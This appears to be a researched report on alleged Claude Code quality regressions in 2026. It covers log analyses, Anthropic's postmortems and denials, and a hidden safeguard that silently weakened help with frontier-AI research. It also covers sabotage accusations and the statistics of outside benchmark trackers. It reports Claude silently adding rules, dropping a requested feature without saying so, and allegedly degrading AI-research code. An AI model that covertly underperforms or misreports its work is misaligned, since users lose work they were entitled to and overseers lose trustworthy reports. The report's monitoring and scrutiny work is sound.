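Another measure came from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever Claude is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it made Claude keep working. It did this 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and Vanik reports no cases before that date.

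Vanik called March "a complete and utter loss", but in his prompts after March 8, words like "great" still outnumbered words like "broken" by three to one, down from 4.4 to one.

### Estimating the length of hidden thinking

Vanik's central claim was that Claude had started to think less. This was hard to check because between March 5 and 12 the text of Claude's thinking disappeared from his logs.

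Each thinking block still had a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature contains Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and that only Anthropic has the key. However, longer reasoning produces a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both the text and the signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. His estimates imply about 0.38 characters of text per character of signature, so a 1,560-character signature stands for about 590 characters of thinking.

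By this method, the median thinking block had about 2,200 characters before February 9. It fell to about 720 in late February, a drop of 67%, and to 560 in the first days of March. After March 12 it was about 600.

The method is reasonable, and the February drop doesn't depend on it. All the thinking was visible until March 4, so Vanik could have measured the thinking blocks directly. McCanna notes that the visible text is only a summary of the reasoning, but a summary should usually get shorter when the reasoning does.

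It is less clear that shorter blocks mean less thinking. If Claude went from thinking once for 2,200 characters to thinking three times between tool calls, for about 730 characters each, the median block length would fall by two-thirds while the total stayed the same. Adaptive thinking can spread reasoning out like this, and Vanik did not publish the total thinking per task. The median also leaves out turns on which Claude didn't think, since they have no thinking block.

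### Cherny's two replies

Boris Cherny replied on GitHub and Hacker News on April 6. Cherny said that hiding the thinking changed only the display, that it saved the time needed to write summaries, and that users could turn them back on. Cherny suspected that Claude had read transcripts with no visible thinking and wrongly concluded that no thinking had taken place.

That objection can't explain the February drop, because the thinking was still visible then. Cherny offered "two changes in Feb" as an explanation. These were adaptive thinking, which became the default with Opus 4.6 on February 9, and medium effort. But medium effort came in March, so of the two, only adaptive thinking could have contributed to the February drop.

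Hiding the thinking could also make results worse without changing how Claude thinks. The Hacker News user Wowfunhappy read the thinking to stop Claude when it was going wrong. Another user, gck1, had programs that scanned the thinking for words like "pragmatic" and automatically interrupted Claude. Without the text, neither user could catch mistakes as early.

After Laurenzo replied that no effort setting had helped, someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any other internal change that could be responsible. He said he did not, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Anthropic had shipped the faulty caching change eleven days earlier but may not yet have traced the bug.

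About five hours after his first reply, Cherny reached a different conclusion about five sessions whose IDs another user, JamesSwift, had sent him. Anthropic's telemetry showed that every request in those sessions already used high effort, so the medium default could not be the cause. Claude had invented a version number for the payment service Stripe, the end of a code-commit identifier, and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning on each of those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns", that Anthropic was investigating, and that users could switch it off in the meantime.

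This is the most direct evidence that adaptive thinking did harm, because Cherny could see both the settings and the amount of reasoning. But it covers only five sessions, which one user had picked because they went badly. Claude often skips thinking on easy steps and gets them right, and these sessions don't show how often turns without thinking go wrong. JamesSwift switched adaptive thinking off and soon reported similar failures, but another user, allisdust, said the same setting made "a huge amount of difference".

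Laurenzo's GitHub issue was still closed, and several people asked why Cherny had not reopened it. Anyone who read only the GitHub page would have learned about the effort setting but not the turns without reasoning.

### The logs against the April postmortem

The postmortem lists three changes and does not mention adaptive thinking. Vanik's weekly figures can be set beside the dates.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | What changed |
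|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | adaptive thinking (February 9) |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | medium effort (March 3 or 4); thinking starts to disappear from logs (March 5) |
| March 9 | 2.2 | all thinking hidden (from March 12) |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | caching bug (March 26) |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

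Most of the decline came before any of the three changes in the postmortem. The ratio was already down to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of them. Adaptive thinking fits that drop better, but it can't explain the whole decline, because the ratio had fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 before adaptive thinking began on February 9. The 21.8 is uncertain, since the logs cover only three days of the week it comes from.

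Medium effort is the only listed change that fits the break on March 8, and Vanik, as a Max subscriber, would have had the new default. But Laurenzo had told Cherny that her team was already using maximum effort. Vanik wrote in the bcherny thread that he had also switched adaptive thinking off. Neither gave dates for these settings. If Laurenzo's team chose maximum effort only after noticing a problem, the medium default could have affected the team's first days of trouble in March.

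However, the thinking estimates do not support this explanation. If the new default had made Claude think much less in these sessions, the median block should have become shorter, but it was slightly longer after March 12 than in the first five days of March. In the same thread, Vanik claimed that Claude was thinking at about a tenth of its former depth, but by his own figures it was about a quarter.

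The caching bug came too late to explain either break. It could have contributed to the later rise in Vanik's interruptions, from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last nine days of the logs, since it was active for six or seven of those days. The bug only affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, and nobody has published whether his had been. The length limits were introduced two weeks after the logs end.

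The three changes can't explain some of the complaints. The Hacker News user nrds ran Claude through a different harness, whose behaviour had barely changed since December, and found that the models had become "unusable in the past month". Another user, summarity, saw the same signs of haste in Opus 4.6 through GitHub Copilot. If they were right, something outside Claude Code had changed as well. But Anthropic said it had confirmed that its API was unaffected, and two anecdotes are weak evidence against that.

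Complaints about usage limits may also have had an earlier cause. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) describes Sean Swanson's analysis of 119,866 requests. Until March 5, all of Swanson's cached text lasted an hour. From March 8, between 83% and 93% of new cache entries lasted only five minutes, so even a short break was costly. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the change was deliberate and argued that it lowered costs overall. Agent Hypervisor later took the postmortem to mean that the caching bug replaced Swanson's explanation. The bug does not fully replace it, because Swanson measured a change that Anthropic had acknowledged and that began almost three weeks before the bug.

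Agent Hypervisor also suggests that the caching bug may have caused the turns without reasoning, since a session that loses its old thinking would look much like one that never had any. An outsider might confuse the two, but Cherny was reading the transcripts and telemetry, where they should look different. He reported that Claude had produced no new thinking on those turns, whereas the bug removed earlier thinking from what Claude received.

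Willison concluded after the postmortem that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. The first claim holds for March and April. The second is harder to establish while adaptive thinking remains unexplained, because the model itself determines when to skip thinking.

### What else could have changed the numbers

In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he was running five to ten or more, across ten projects, and his busiest day was March 7, the day before the supposed break. Someone who supervises ten agents has less time to guide each one. New projects can also need less reading because they have less existing code.

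The good period also has a much smaller sample. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of all its edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 from March 8 to 23. A few unusual tasks could have shifted its figures noticeably. It probably also mixes two models, since Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 partway through.

Fewer file reads don't always mean worse work. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 "calls tools less often and reasons more", often with better results. In Vanik's case, 26% of March requests came from subagents, helpers that Claude starts for jobs such as research. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis may have counted the edit as uninformed.

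The zero in the stop-hook figures is the weakest of the headline results. Vanik wrote the hook in response to the behaviour it catches, adding each phrase after a particular incident, so it probably wasn't running in February. He could have searched the older transcripts for the same phrases, but the analysis doesn't say whether he did. At the March rate, the good period's roughly 16,000 tool calls should have produced about 25 matches, so finding none in those transcripts would be real evidence of a change.

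Claude both did the analysis and wrote it up, ending with a plea to Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think". Some readers dismissed the analysis for this reason. Claude's authorship doesn't invalidate a count of file reads, but several of the figures are inconsistent. The stated total for the stop hook is 173, but its daily totals add up to 176 and its categories to 149. More seriously, Claude reported that requests rose 80-fold from February to March, from 1,498 to 119,341, while Vanik typed about the same number of prompts. The February count can't be complete, because he sent 5,608 prompts that month and each one needs at least one request.

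Claude also inferred that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to server load. Before March 8, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, and afterwards 8.8 times. But the best hour afterwards, 1 a.m. Pacific time, contained only 13 thinking blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the ratio is again 2.6. The logs are therefore not good evidence that the time of day had begun to matter more.

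A control group would have settled many of these doubts. Vanik had dozens of agents working on similar tasks, so he could have switched adaptive thinking off for a random half and compared the two halves over the same days. Any change in projects or supervision would then have affected both equally. No outside group seems to have published a reanalysis of his logs, so the arithmetic remains largely unchecked.

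Even so, something probably happened. The normalised measures all moved in the same direction over two months, and a shift from reading to writing can't explain the self-reversals and interruptions. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code was working worse for Vanik in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence about why.

### A user whose results improved

Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, did a similar study of a different user's logs and found the opposite for the first half of February. The study covers 2,837 tasks from December 5 to February 16 and compares Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which Christie had through Anthropic's early access programme.

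Opus 4.6 did think less often than Opus 4.5, on 59% of tasks compared with 75%. The share fell from 76% to 43% on trivial tasks but rose from 77% to 94% on complex ones. When Opus 4.6 did think, it wrote about 4,070 characters on average, up from 2,580. It also made twice as many tool calls for research as for writing code, whereas Opus 4.5 had divided them about equally. The share of failed tasks fell from 12.0% to 5.4%.

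This is how adaptive thinking should work, and it makes a general collapse on February 9 unlikely. But Christie's data stop on February 16, just as Vanik's ratio dropped to 2.8, and cover none of the March changes. They also come from one person, and a small Claude model judged which tasks had failed. Christie calls the findings anecdotal. Both studies could be right if adaptive thinking worked well for most tasks but not for the long, unattended systems programming that Vanik's agents were doing.

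### Adaptive thinking after April

Anthropic has not published the result of the investigation that Cherny mentioned. In mid-April he said the company had ruled out adaptive thinking as a cause of allowances being used up quickly, but that complaint was separate from the one about fabrications.

Anthropic kept adaptive thinking and made it harder to avoid. Opus 4.7, released a week before the postmortem, no longer supported a fixed thinking budget, so the workaround Cherny had recommended did not work on it. Anthropic said that adaptive thinking had "improved meaningfully" and gave as its example that the model was less prone to overthinking, whereas Vanik and JamesSwift had complained of too little thinking.

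In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that users were now "forced to use Adaptive Thinking", though they could still ask Claude to think carefully. The software developer Schmalbach objected that users who could once buy a large amount of reasoning could now only choose a high effort level and hope to get it. The day after the release, Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.7 Adaptive Thinking Criticism Spurs Fixes* (2026) relayed a report by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Anthropic was exploring fixes because the model thought too little about some tasks outside mathematics and programming. Blockchain.News is a weak source, but the complaint resembles Cherny's own finding.

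AWS, however, says in its documentation for later Claude models that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. This is compatible with what Cherny saw, because a model can do better on average over thousands of tasks and still skip thinking on a few that need it.

Vanik had asked Anthropic to report how many tokens Claude uses for thinking, even if the text stays hidden. The API now does this in a field called thinking_tokens, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, counts the full reasoning and not just the summary. A developer who wants to repeat his study no longer has to estimate the number from the length of an encrypted string.

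## Whether quality was lowered on purpose

Less thinking takes less computing power, so many users who found Claude hasty thought Anthropic had reduced its thinking to save computing power. Anthropic has repeatedly denied lowering quality on purpose, but its wording has varied, and some denials cover much more than others.

### What the denials cover

On September 9, 2025, Anthropic wrote on its status page that it never intentionally degrades model quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Since "other factors" can be anything, this rules out every deliberate reduction. In its September 17 postmortem, the company made a narrower claim, denying that it reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". That rules out switching to a smaller model at busy hours, but not running the model more cheaply for everyone at all hours or reducing quality for safety.

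The September 17 sentence also leaves out the word "intentionally". Taken literally, it was probably wrong about the top-k bug, which depended on batch size and therefore on how busy the server was. Anthropic presumably meant that it has no policy of lowering quality when servers are busy.

In its April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". The denial applies whatever the reason, but only to models, and the three faults the postmortem then described were all in the software around them. A company could deliberately lower the effort setting, cut the conversation history and shorten the replies without changing the model.

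In the same postmortem, Anthropic promises extra testing for "any change that could trade off against intelligence". It evidently expected to consider more such changes, so the denial can't mean that Anthropic never trades quality for something else. It may mean only that Anthropic never sets out to make Claude worse, which wouldn't answer the main accusation, that it made Claude worse to save money.

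### Deliberate changes and deliberate losses

A company can make a change on purpose without expecting it to hurt quality. The table separates whether a change was deliberate from whether Anthropic expected it to hurt quality, based on Anthropic's own account of the six faults. For the caching change, it also separates what Anthropic intended from what the bug did.

| Change | Meant to save time or computing? | Did Anthropic expect worse results? |
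|---|---|---|
| Misrouted short requests | no | no |
| Corrupted output | yes | no |
| Top-k fault | yes | no |
| Medium effort by default | yes | yes, slightly |
| Clearing old thinking once | yes | not stated |
| Clearing it on every turn | no | no |
| Length limits | yes | no |

The bugs are unlikely to have been secret attempts to save resources. Putting Thai words in an English answer saves nothing, and the caching bug made the servers process the same text repeatedly. Anthropic also accepted a small loss of efficiency to fix the top-k bug. Of the deliberate changes, only the change to the default effort level is confirmed to have been made when Anthropic knew it would lower quality.

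### The case for and against the effort default

Anthropic has a fairly strong defence. The weights stayed the same, and users could return to the setting they had used in February by selecting high effort. The dialog had let people opt out, and high effort had caused problems too. Boris Cherny, writing as bcherny, said that the Claude Code team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf, and that ideally it would have chosen the lower setting from the start. If Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 at medium effort, few people would have called that a reduction.

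But Anthropic launched the model at high effort, and people had built their work around that for about a month. Effort also affects more than how long Claude thinks. In a July 2026 guide, Anthropic explains that it controls how much work Claude does overall, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. A subscriber on medium could therefore get less thorough work as well as faster work. Most users stayed on medium, so the default in effect determined what they got.

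It is harder to tell whether the change was meant to save Anthropic money. In the postmortem, Anthropic gives shorter waits as the main reason and adds that medium effort "helped maximize users' usage limits". Suppose a weekly allowance covers 300 units of computing, and a task takes three units at high effort and two at medium. A subscriber with 200 tasks can finish 100 at high effort or 150 at medium. Anthropic supplies 300 units either way, so only the subscriber benefits. A subscriber with only 50 tasks never reaches the limit, so switching to medium cuts their use from 150 units to 100 and saves Anthropic 50 units. Anthropic has not published how much computing the change saved or how many subscribers were of each kind.

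Anthropic restored high effort in an order that fits a concern about cost. According to the release notes, customers who pay by the token, and so cover the cost of extra thinking themselves, got it back about two weeks before Pro and Max subscribers. But Anthropic may also have been trying to protect subscribers' usage allowances, which many were complaining about at the time, so the order doesn't settle whether cost was the reason.

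Critics are right that Anthropic knowingly made Claude Code less capable by default, though that doesn't necessarily mean it did so secretly. The April denial is true of this change only if "our models" excludes the settings Anthropic chooses for them, and a subscriber who had never opened the settings would have had little reason to make that distinction.

### Whether Anthropic announced it

The notes that Anthropic published for version 2.1.68 on March 4 open with the new default and include instructions for changing it. Some accounts nevertheless say that Anthropic told nobody. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut* wrongly claims that there was no changelog entry at the time. It also claims that there was no email and no release note that flagged an effect on customers. On March 12, Chaban (2026), in *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It*, complained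 that Anthropic had "quietly changed" the setting, but correctly named the release that contained the change.

The complaint is stronger if it is about what the notes left out. They called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and said it works well for most tasks, but did not mention that Anthropic's own tests had found slightly lower intelligence at that setting. Unless the dialog mentioned it, users first learned of that result from the postmortem seven weeks later.

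The notes also named only some of the customers who got the medium default. The dialog would have reached more people, but only if somebody was there to read it. A company that ran Claude Code from an overnight script could easily have missed both.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, less than seven weeks after the April denial, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in a class above Opus. It was designed to give some users weaker help without telling them. The launch post described safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). When a request fell into one of these areas, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user got a notice.

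*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch post left out another safeguard. Anthropic described it only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with the infrastructure for training them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but interventions would "limit Claude's effectiveness". The system card stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

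Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is a tiny share of all traffic but could be a large share of those organisations' requests. For example, if 10,000 organisations send 1,000 requests each, 0.03% of the total is 3,000 requests. If nearly all of these come from ten organisations, which send 10,000 requests between them, about 30% of their requests get weakened help. The real share was probably lower, because a company that trains language models is likely to send far more requests than average.

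#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave safety as its reason. It feared that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems faster, without safeguards as good as Anthropic's. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but they do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

After the protests, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

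#### The critics' objection

Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy, but only the secrecy bears on Anthropic's denials. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI". It asks why requests about AI research couldn't go visibly to a weaker model, as requests about biology did. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* similarly asks why, if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

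That essay also points out that users can't report false alarms they can't see, whereas reports of visible ones have helped Anthropic make its filters more accurate. Anthropic could also have widened the hidden safeguard later, and users who noticed worse answers would not have known whether the safeguard or an ordinary regression was the cause.

Others suspected a commercial motive. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, Goldman reported. The safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart here because either could lead to the same restriction. Anthropic's wish to release the model soon explains the secrecy better than either motive does.

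#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on June 10, a day after the release. It announced that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff," almost the same words it had used in April about medium effort.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms with the visible version. A commenter on the essay about silent safeguards was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have realized this without the notice.

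### What the case does to a general denial

If weaker help counts as degradation, the hidden safeguard contradicts the policy that Anthropic stated on September 9, 2025 and again in April 2026. The safeguard was intentional, it affected the model's answers, and concern about rival developers surely counts among the policy's "other factors". The contradiction would remain even though the safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, because the policy used the word "never". The safeguard does not contradict the September 17 denial, because it had nothing to do with demand, time of day or server load.

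The case is weak evidence that Anthropic secretly cut quality in the two earlier episodes. The safeguard selected requests by subject, for a stated reason, and Anthropic described the policy in a public 319-page system card on the day of release. A company trying to deceive everyone would have left it out. But users whose answers the safeguard weakened could not tell from those answers, and might never open the system card.

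Before June, a defender of Anthropic could argue that the company would not knowingly give a customer a worse answer while appearing to do its best. Defenders can no longer rely on that general claim and need evidence about the particular case.

### The claims of August 2026

In August 2026, some people claimed that Anthropic was testing lower effort levels. The claims remain unproven, and neither Anthropic nor any established news outlet appears to have confirmed them.

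*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists high as the default effort for Opus 5, then the default model for Max subscribers, which gives a baseline for checking such a claim. If a subscriber found medium selected without having changed anything, that would suggest a test, though not a secret one, since the subscriber could see the setting. It would be much more serious if the screen showed high while the server applied a lower setting.

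A test would also be hard to tell apart from the gradual rollouts Anthropic had promised in April, in which some users have a new setting while others still have the old one.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

The accusations in November were more serious. On November 24 the developer Pietro Schirano, who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for AI research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views.

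On November 27 a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and built the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects, and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that one program ran 1.6 times faster without Claude's changes.

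Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating platform called Keeper, said Claude had sabotaged a model that estimates users' IQ and had "silently added rules" to ignore their preferences about skin tone. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a log that Kozloski posted. In the log, Claude apparently agreed to add a racial criterion, later removed it, and did not report the removal.

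#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied to Schirano on November 25 that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". This is more precise than the earlier denials because it specifies a subject, AI research, and a stage, serving. Arbus then said that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills while training its new model, Fable 5.2.

Anthropic had announced that limit at launch, as KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) confirms. In work such as optimising code for AI chips or improving the architecture of language models, Fable 5.2 is only about as capable as Opus 5.5. Anthropic said that the limit did not affect conventional machine-learning research or agentic programming. The limit is deliberate, but it is public and the same for every user.

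In a longer post on November 27, Arbus wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He thought some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. This also happened with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training limit. Arbus asked affected users to send session IDs. He also noted that screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card were circulating, so the June policy was helping to spread the November accusations.

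#### What the evidence supports

Nobody has proved sabotage. Two training runs on one person's project can differ for many reasons, including settings and data preparation. The speed-up is better evidence of a fault because anyone with the code could measure it, but it shows only that Claude wrote slow code. KIberblick notes that some accusers used a competitor's model as the judge. It also cites Hacker News users who found Claude and OpenAI's Codex equally clumsy on tasks outside well-documented areas.

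Schirano said that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when confronted. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, replied that interrogating a model proves nothing. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports Breunig's reply and an experiment by Xinya Du. After Du corrected the experiment, the gap that had seemed to support the accusation shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. This makes a large effect less likely but doesn't exclude a small one. Claude had also written about a quarter more code, whereas a saboteur might be expected to do less.

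Anthropic's explanation is also unproven. Overcaution fits Kozloski's log, if the log is accurate, but Arbus said only that some reports looked like overcaution. As of November 28, there was no independent investigation that others could check. The training limit on Fable 5.2 may also affect tasks that users regard as ordinary machine learning, because its boundary is vague.

If Kozloski's account is right, Claude delivered less than the customer asked for and concealed it, although nobody at Anthropic had decided that it should. Many users would object to that as strongly as to the June safeguard. Pearl sees the difference between the two as one of intent. They also differ in practice, because Anthropic could make the June safeguard visible within days, while nobody may know about a rule that Claude invents during a task until somebody reads the log.

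### What would tell the explanations apart

A complaint about bad answers isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a mistake, a decision to cut costs, or a concealed reduction in quality, because the answers may look the same. The differences would show up mostly in records from before and during the change.

| Evidence | Mistake | Cost decision | Concealed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | no loss, or the faulty case left out | a loss that somebody accepted | a loss that somebody accepted or wanted |
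| Design documents | describe something other than what the software did | give the saving as a reason | include a plan to keep users from finding out |
| Setting shown to the user | may be wrong by accident | matches what the server applies | may deliberately differ from it |
| Notice to users | none, because nobody knew | given, perhaps in flattering terms | missing or false |

The caching bug fits the first column, by Anthropic's account of its design. The Fable 5 safeguard mostly fits the last, except that Anthropic disclosed the policy while hiding each use of it. The tests and notice for medium effort fit the middle column, but the design documents are missing. "Cost decision" would be an unfair name for it if those documents dealt almost entirely with frozen screens and long waits. If they contained a target for how much computing to save, Anthropic would have left an important reason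 out of its public explanation.

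## Whether outsiders can detect a silent change

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem led an outside company, Marginlab, to start testing Claude Code every day. Its tracker runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems, and publishes the share that Claude solves. The tracker always uses the latest Claude Code release and the best available model. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that it runs the tasks directly in Claude Code, with no harness of its own, so that the results match what a developer would get. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the user qwesr123 quotes Marginlab's description of itself as having "no affiliation to frontier model providers".

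A test like this can detect a fault in either the harness or the servers, but it can't distinguish between the two. The tracker also records tokens, tool calls, running time and cost, any of which may change while the pass rate stays the same. The 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so Marginlab ran them on a $200-a-month subscription.

### The January 2026 alert

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant drop, from 58% to 54% over 30 days. In a Hacker News thread about the drop, copied on the site frontpage, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic acknowledged the harness fault of January 26 to 28 but did not describe it.

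That fault can't explain the alert, because it was present for at most three of the 30 daily runs. To lower the monthly average by four points, the pass rate on those three days would have had to fall by 40 points, to 18%. If the fault affected only two runs, Claude would have had to fail nearly every task in them. Most of the drop must have come from something else, or from chance.

The user gpm suggested another possible cause. Anthropic may at first have tuned its prompts too closely to benchmarks, then adjusted them as it learned more about real use. In that case, the score could fall while the product improved.

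The user ofirpress, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, thought the tracker's sample was too small. He would have used 300 tasks, run them five or ten times a day and averaged the results. Another user, goldenarm, called its daily threshold of 14 points "meaningless".

### How many runs it takes

If Claude solves a share *p* of the tasks and the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error for *n* runs is about

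1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a pass rate of 58%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points for one day's 50 runs, 5 points for a week's 350, and 2.5 points for a month's 1,500. Goldenarm was right about the daily figure, but January's four-point drop was measured over a month and exceeds the monthly margin.

However, this treats the earlier 58% as exact. If Marginlab had estimated it from another 1,500 runs, the margin for the difference would be about 3.5 points, and the drop would still be significant. With only 350 runs, the margin would be nearly 6 points, and the drop would not be significant. Testing for a change every day at the usual 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, even if nothing changed.

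It takes more data to detect a small drop reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, an outsider needs about this many runs before the change and the same number after it:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 58% to 55% would take about 4,300 runs before the change and 4,300 after it. At 50 runs a day, each set would take 86 days, while medium effort lasted 34 days by the postmortem's dates. At $2 to $3 a run, the 8,600 runs would cost between $17,000 and $26,000.

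Detecting a change takes far fewer runs if the tasks are the same before and after. The formula above assumes a new random selection of tasks each time, so part of the noise comes from one period having harder tasks than the other. With fixed tasks, the only noise comes from tasks that Claude sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

Suppose that Claude always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 12, and solves the other 18 half the time. The pass rate is again 58%. The 18 inconsistent tasks are 36% of the total, close to the 37% that Bjarnason and colleagues found for one of their agents. When tasks differ in this way, the formula should use the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the individual tasks, which is 18 × 0.25 / 50, or 0.09, instead of about 0.24. This reduces the number of runs needed to about 1,600 on each side, or 32 days.

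Marginlab calculates its thresholds as if every run were an independent coin toss. If it uses the same 50 tasks each day, those thresholds are too wide, and January's drop is harder to attribute to chance than it first appears.

The comparison fails if the tasks change, as they did between BridgeMind's two tests of Opus 4.6. Even with a fixed set, running the 50 tasks more often won't reveal harm to a kind of work they don't include.

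### A four-day fault and an idle hour

Anthropic's length limits were in the system prompt for four days in April, long enough for Marginlab to do 200 runs. If the limits lowered the pass rate from 58% to 55%, 200 runs would have about a 14% chance of showing a significant drop, or about 29% if the analysis took the fixed tasks into account. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop within four days, a tracker would need an accurate earlier baseline and roughly 200 runs a day on fixed tasks, or 530 a day on new ones. The 1,500 or more that ofirpress suggested would have been more than enough.

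Even so, a larger tracker could have missed this fault, because Anthropic shipped the limits together with Opus 4.7. A tracker that always uses the best model would have switched to it that day, and its scores would have combined any harm from the limits with the gains from a better model. There were no earlier results for Opus 4.7 to compare with.

An outsider could isolate the effect of a change to Claude Code by running two versions of it side by side with the same model and tasks. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so anyone can keep an old version for as long as the servers accept it. Both versions would use the same servers on the same day, so any consistent difference would come from Claude Code itself.

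Ordinary benchmarks would not have triggered the caching bug, however many times an outsider ran them, because their sessions, like those in Anthropic's own evals, are never idle for an hour. An outsider would have had to suspect that idle time mattered and write a test for it.

### What the trackers showed from March onward

On April 6, 2026, Marginlab's tracker still showed "Nominal" despite the complaints about Claude Code. StanAngeloff pointed this out in the Hacker News thread about Laurenzo's session logs, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. The medium effort setting and the caching bug were both active on that date.

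"Nominal" means only that no drop had reached the threshold. For Opus 4.6, the thresholds were 13.8 points for a day, 4.8 for a week and 2.3 for 1,400 runs, about a month's worth. Anthropic had measured only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and a loss of one or two points would not have set off an alert. Adaptive thinking would have been even harder to detect because it became the default when Opus 4.6 came out, so any baseline for that model already included its effects.

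Another reason for the gap between the tracker and the complaints, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, is that Claude can recover from its mistakes. This ability had also helped hide the 2025 bugs from Anthropic's evals. Marginlab's other measurements might have shown more than the pass rate did. Switching from high to medium effort should noticeably reduce the number of output tokens, even if Claude solves nearly as many tasks.

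The user fxtentacle argued that Anthropic had no financial reason to reduce the model's thinking if the tracker paid for its tokens, and that the company could in any case recognise the benchmark and give it full effort. Marginlab runs the tracker on a subscription, which answers the first objection but not the second. However, Anthropic couldn't deliberately hide a bug it hadn't noticed.

Results since April are mixed. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports a pass rate on SWE-Bench-Pro of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's rate held for a month, then fell to about 52% over a week. The post is undated, but Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, so the fall can't have begun before mid-May. The drop is borderline statistically significant if the 52% is one day's result from 50 tasks, but it would be strong evidence of a decline if the 52% is an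 average for the week. Brown, who sells access to competing models through a single service, doesn't know the cause and mentions lower-precision number formats, routing and server load as possibilities.

Another tracker, AI Stupid Level, had found no sustained decline in Opus 5 as of November 13. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a test of seven coding tasks, each attempted seven times, every four hours. To find small but lasting drops, the tracker uses a Page-Hinkley detector, which keeps a running total of how far each day's result is below the average so far, minus a small allowance for noise. Good days lower the total, and the detector raises an alarm if the total gets too high. A loss too small to notice on any one day can therefore add up over several weeks.

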